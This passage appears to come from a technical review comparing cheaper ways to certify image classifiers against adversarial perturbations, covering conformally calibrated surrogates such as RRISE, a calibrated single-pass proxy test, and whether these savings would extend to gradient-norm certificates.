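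A prediction of p is not a lower bound on p, so they measure how far the surrogate overshoots. For each image in a held-out calibration set, they subtract a sampled lower bound on p from the surrogate's prediction. They sort these differences and choose an offset δ that is at least as large as a share 1 − γ of them, with a small correction for the size of the set. For a new image with predicted probability q, the certified radius is

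σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

If each sampled bound can fail with probability β, then q − δ is at most p with probability at least 1 − β − γ. This is conformal calibration, which requires only that the new image come from the same source as the calibration images.

The RRISE surrogate certified 70.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius zero, compared with 70.9% using 10,000 real copies, and the two methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other on all four datasets. An earlier surrogate by Bhardwaj and colleagues reached 17.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 33.9% for RRISE, even after Park and colleagues added the same calibration to it. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. RRISE is trained with cross-entropy, which is linear in the recorded vote shares, so sampling noise in those shares averages out during training instead of biasing it.

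These headline results allow a failure probability of 25%. With ordinary smoothing, lowering it to 0.1% reduces the certified radius by only about 0.03σ at p = 0.8 with 10,000 copies. With the surrogate, δ has to increase until it covers nearly all of the surrogate's worst errors, and more sampling at deployment cannot reduce those errors. Reaching 0.1%, with half of that allotted to γ, would also take at least 1,999 calibration images, about twice as many as Park and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

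The probability also has a different meaning. In ordinary smoothing, α applies separately to every image, but here it is an average over clean images, so the surrogate could be wrong every time on some unusual kind of image. An attacked image doesn't come from the same source as the calibration set, and an attacker could search for one on which the surrogate is overconfident. The certificate covers the stability of the smoothed classifier, but the answers come from the surrogate, an ordinary network with no such protection. This seems a more serious weakness than the 25%.

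The preparation also takes a lot of computation, with 500 million passes for the CIFAR-10 targets alone. RRISE therefore uses less computation overall than 10,000-copy smoothing only after certifying about 50,000 images, and less than the early-stopping rule only after about 180,000. The same preparation for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take more than five months on the graphics card Cohen and colleagues used in their tests.

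### A cheap test with a calibrated threshold

Zargarbashi and colleagues use ordinary smoothing only on a small calibration set. For new images, they use a proxy test that needs much less computation. The test adds noise to the image once, runs the network, and accepts the prediction if the score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold λ.

To choose λ for a given radius r, they run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. A false approval can occur only on an image that the certificate rejects, so they count how many of those the proxy would approve and pick the lowest λ that keeps the count small enough. An attack could raise the proxy's approval rate, but the approval depends on a noisy copy, so the smoothing theorem limits the rise. To keep false approvals below 5% under attack, it is enough to keep them below

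Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

on clean images. For r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, that is 2.7%. With 400 calibration images and the usual correction for a finite set, the proxy may approve at most nine that the certificate rejects.

On ImageNet at that radius, the comparison came out as follows.

| Method | Images certified | Certified accuracy | Passes for the certificate | Passes including the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
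| Ordinary smoothing | 70.1% | 56.1% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 48.5% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | Not reported | 779 | 829 |

The headline speedup of 1,950 times counts only the certification step. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the whole procedure is 39 times faster. (The proof treats that label as fixed, although a vote over 50 copies can change from run to run when it is close.)

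Ordinary smoothing with fewer copies is a stronger baseline than the table suggests. A radius of 0.14 at σ = 0.5 requires p above 0.61, so 42 agreeing votes out of 50 are enough at α = 0.001. Interpolating between the results that Zargarbashi and colleagues report at other radii suggests that this should certify about 56% of images. That matches the proxy and keeps the guarantee for each image, but takes 100 passes instead of 51. With 829 passes, ordinary smoothing should certify about 69%, close to what the combined method achieves.

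The proxy also weakens quickly as the radius grows. At r = 0.5 it certified 29% of the images, compared with 55% for ordinary smoothing, and at 0.75 it certified none. The permitted rate of false approvals at 0.75 is below 0.1%, and 500 images are too few to demonstrate a rate that low. A version that runs 20,000 copies of each calibration image does better because it can bound an attack's effect on each image separately. With a different network, this version certified 39% at radius 0.75, compared with 60% for smoothing.

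Unlike RRISE's guarantee, this one covers attacked inputs, but it still holds only on average. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the full certificate would have rejected 6% of the images the proxy approved, and 12% of those showing cats and deer. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for uses that can tolerate such errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs deserve the full certificate.

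### Which savings would carry over to the gradient norm

None of these four papers applies its method to a gradient norm, so what follows is calculation and argument, not experiment.

With fewer copies, estimating the gradient improves the certificate little or not at all. When the true gradient is zero, the two-batch estimator's upper bound with 1,000 copies would be about 0.58/σ on CIFAR-10, well above the gradient's maximum of 0.40/σ. With 10,000 copies it would be 0.18/σ on CIFAR-10, which helps a little, and 0.43/σ on ImageNet, which doesn't help. At p = 0.8 on ImageNet, using p alone certifies 0.70σ with 1,000 copies in about a second, and 0.83σ with 100,000 copies in two minutes. Also using the gradient from those 100,000 copies would certify about 1.0σ if the gradient is zero.

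Early stopping should also work well when estimating the gradient norm. Dividing α among ten interim checks enlarges the allowances for error in the norm by only 14%. For an image with a steep gradient, sampling could stop once the estimated norm was close to the maximum possible for p, because more noisy copies could no longer enlarge the radius much. Most uncertain images in Mohapatra and colleagues' tests probably had steep gradients.

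A surrogate could learn to predict the squared norm. The two-batch estimate is unbiased, so its noise would average out over the training set under a squared-error objective, and a modest number of copies per training image might be enough. Calibration is harder because every calibration image needs a tight upper bound on its norm. Using 200,000 copies of each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images would take 200 million passes, fewer than RRISE already uses for its targets. The surrogate would still have the weakness against attacked images.

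The proxy method works with any valid certificate, so a gradient-based one could replace ordinary smoothing during calibration. Running 1.25 million copies of each of 500 ImageNet images would take about 210 hours on Lin and colleagues' card, but this would be needed only once. The gradient helps ℓ1 certificates more than Euclidean ones, but mainly by certifying larger radii, where the proxy's correction for attacks is most severe. At an ℓ1 radius of 1.26σ, the calibration set would need about 540 images before the proxy could approve anything, and several times that to approve a useful share.
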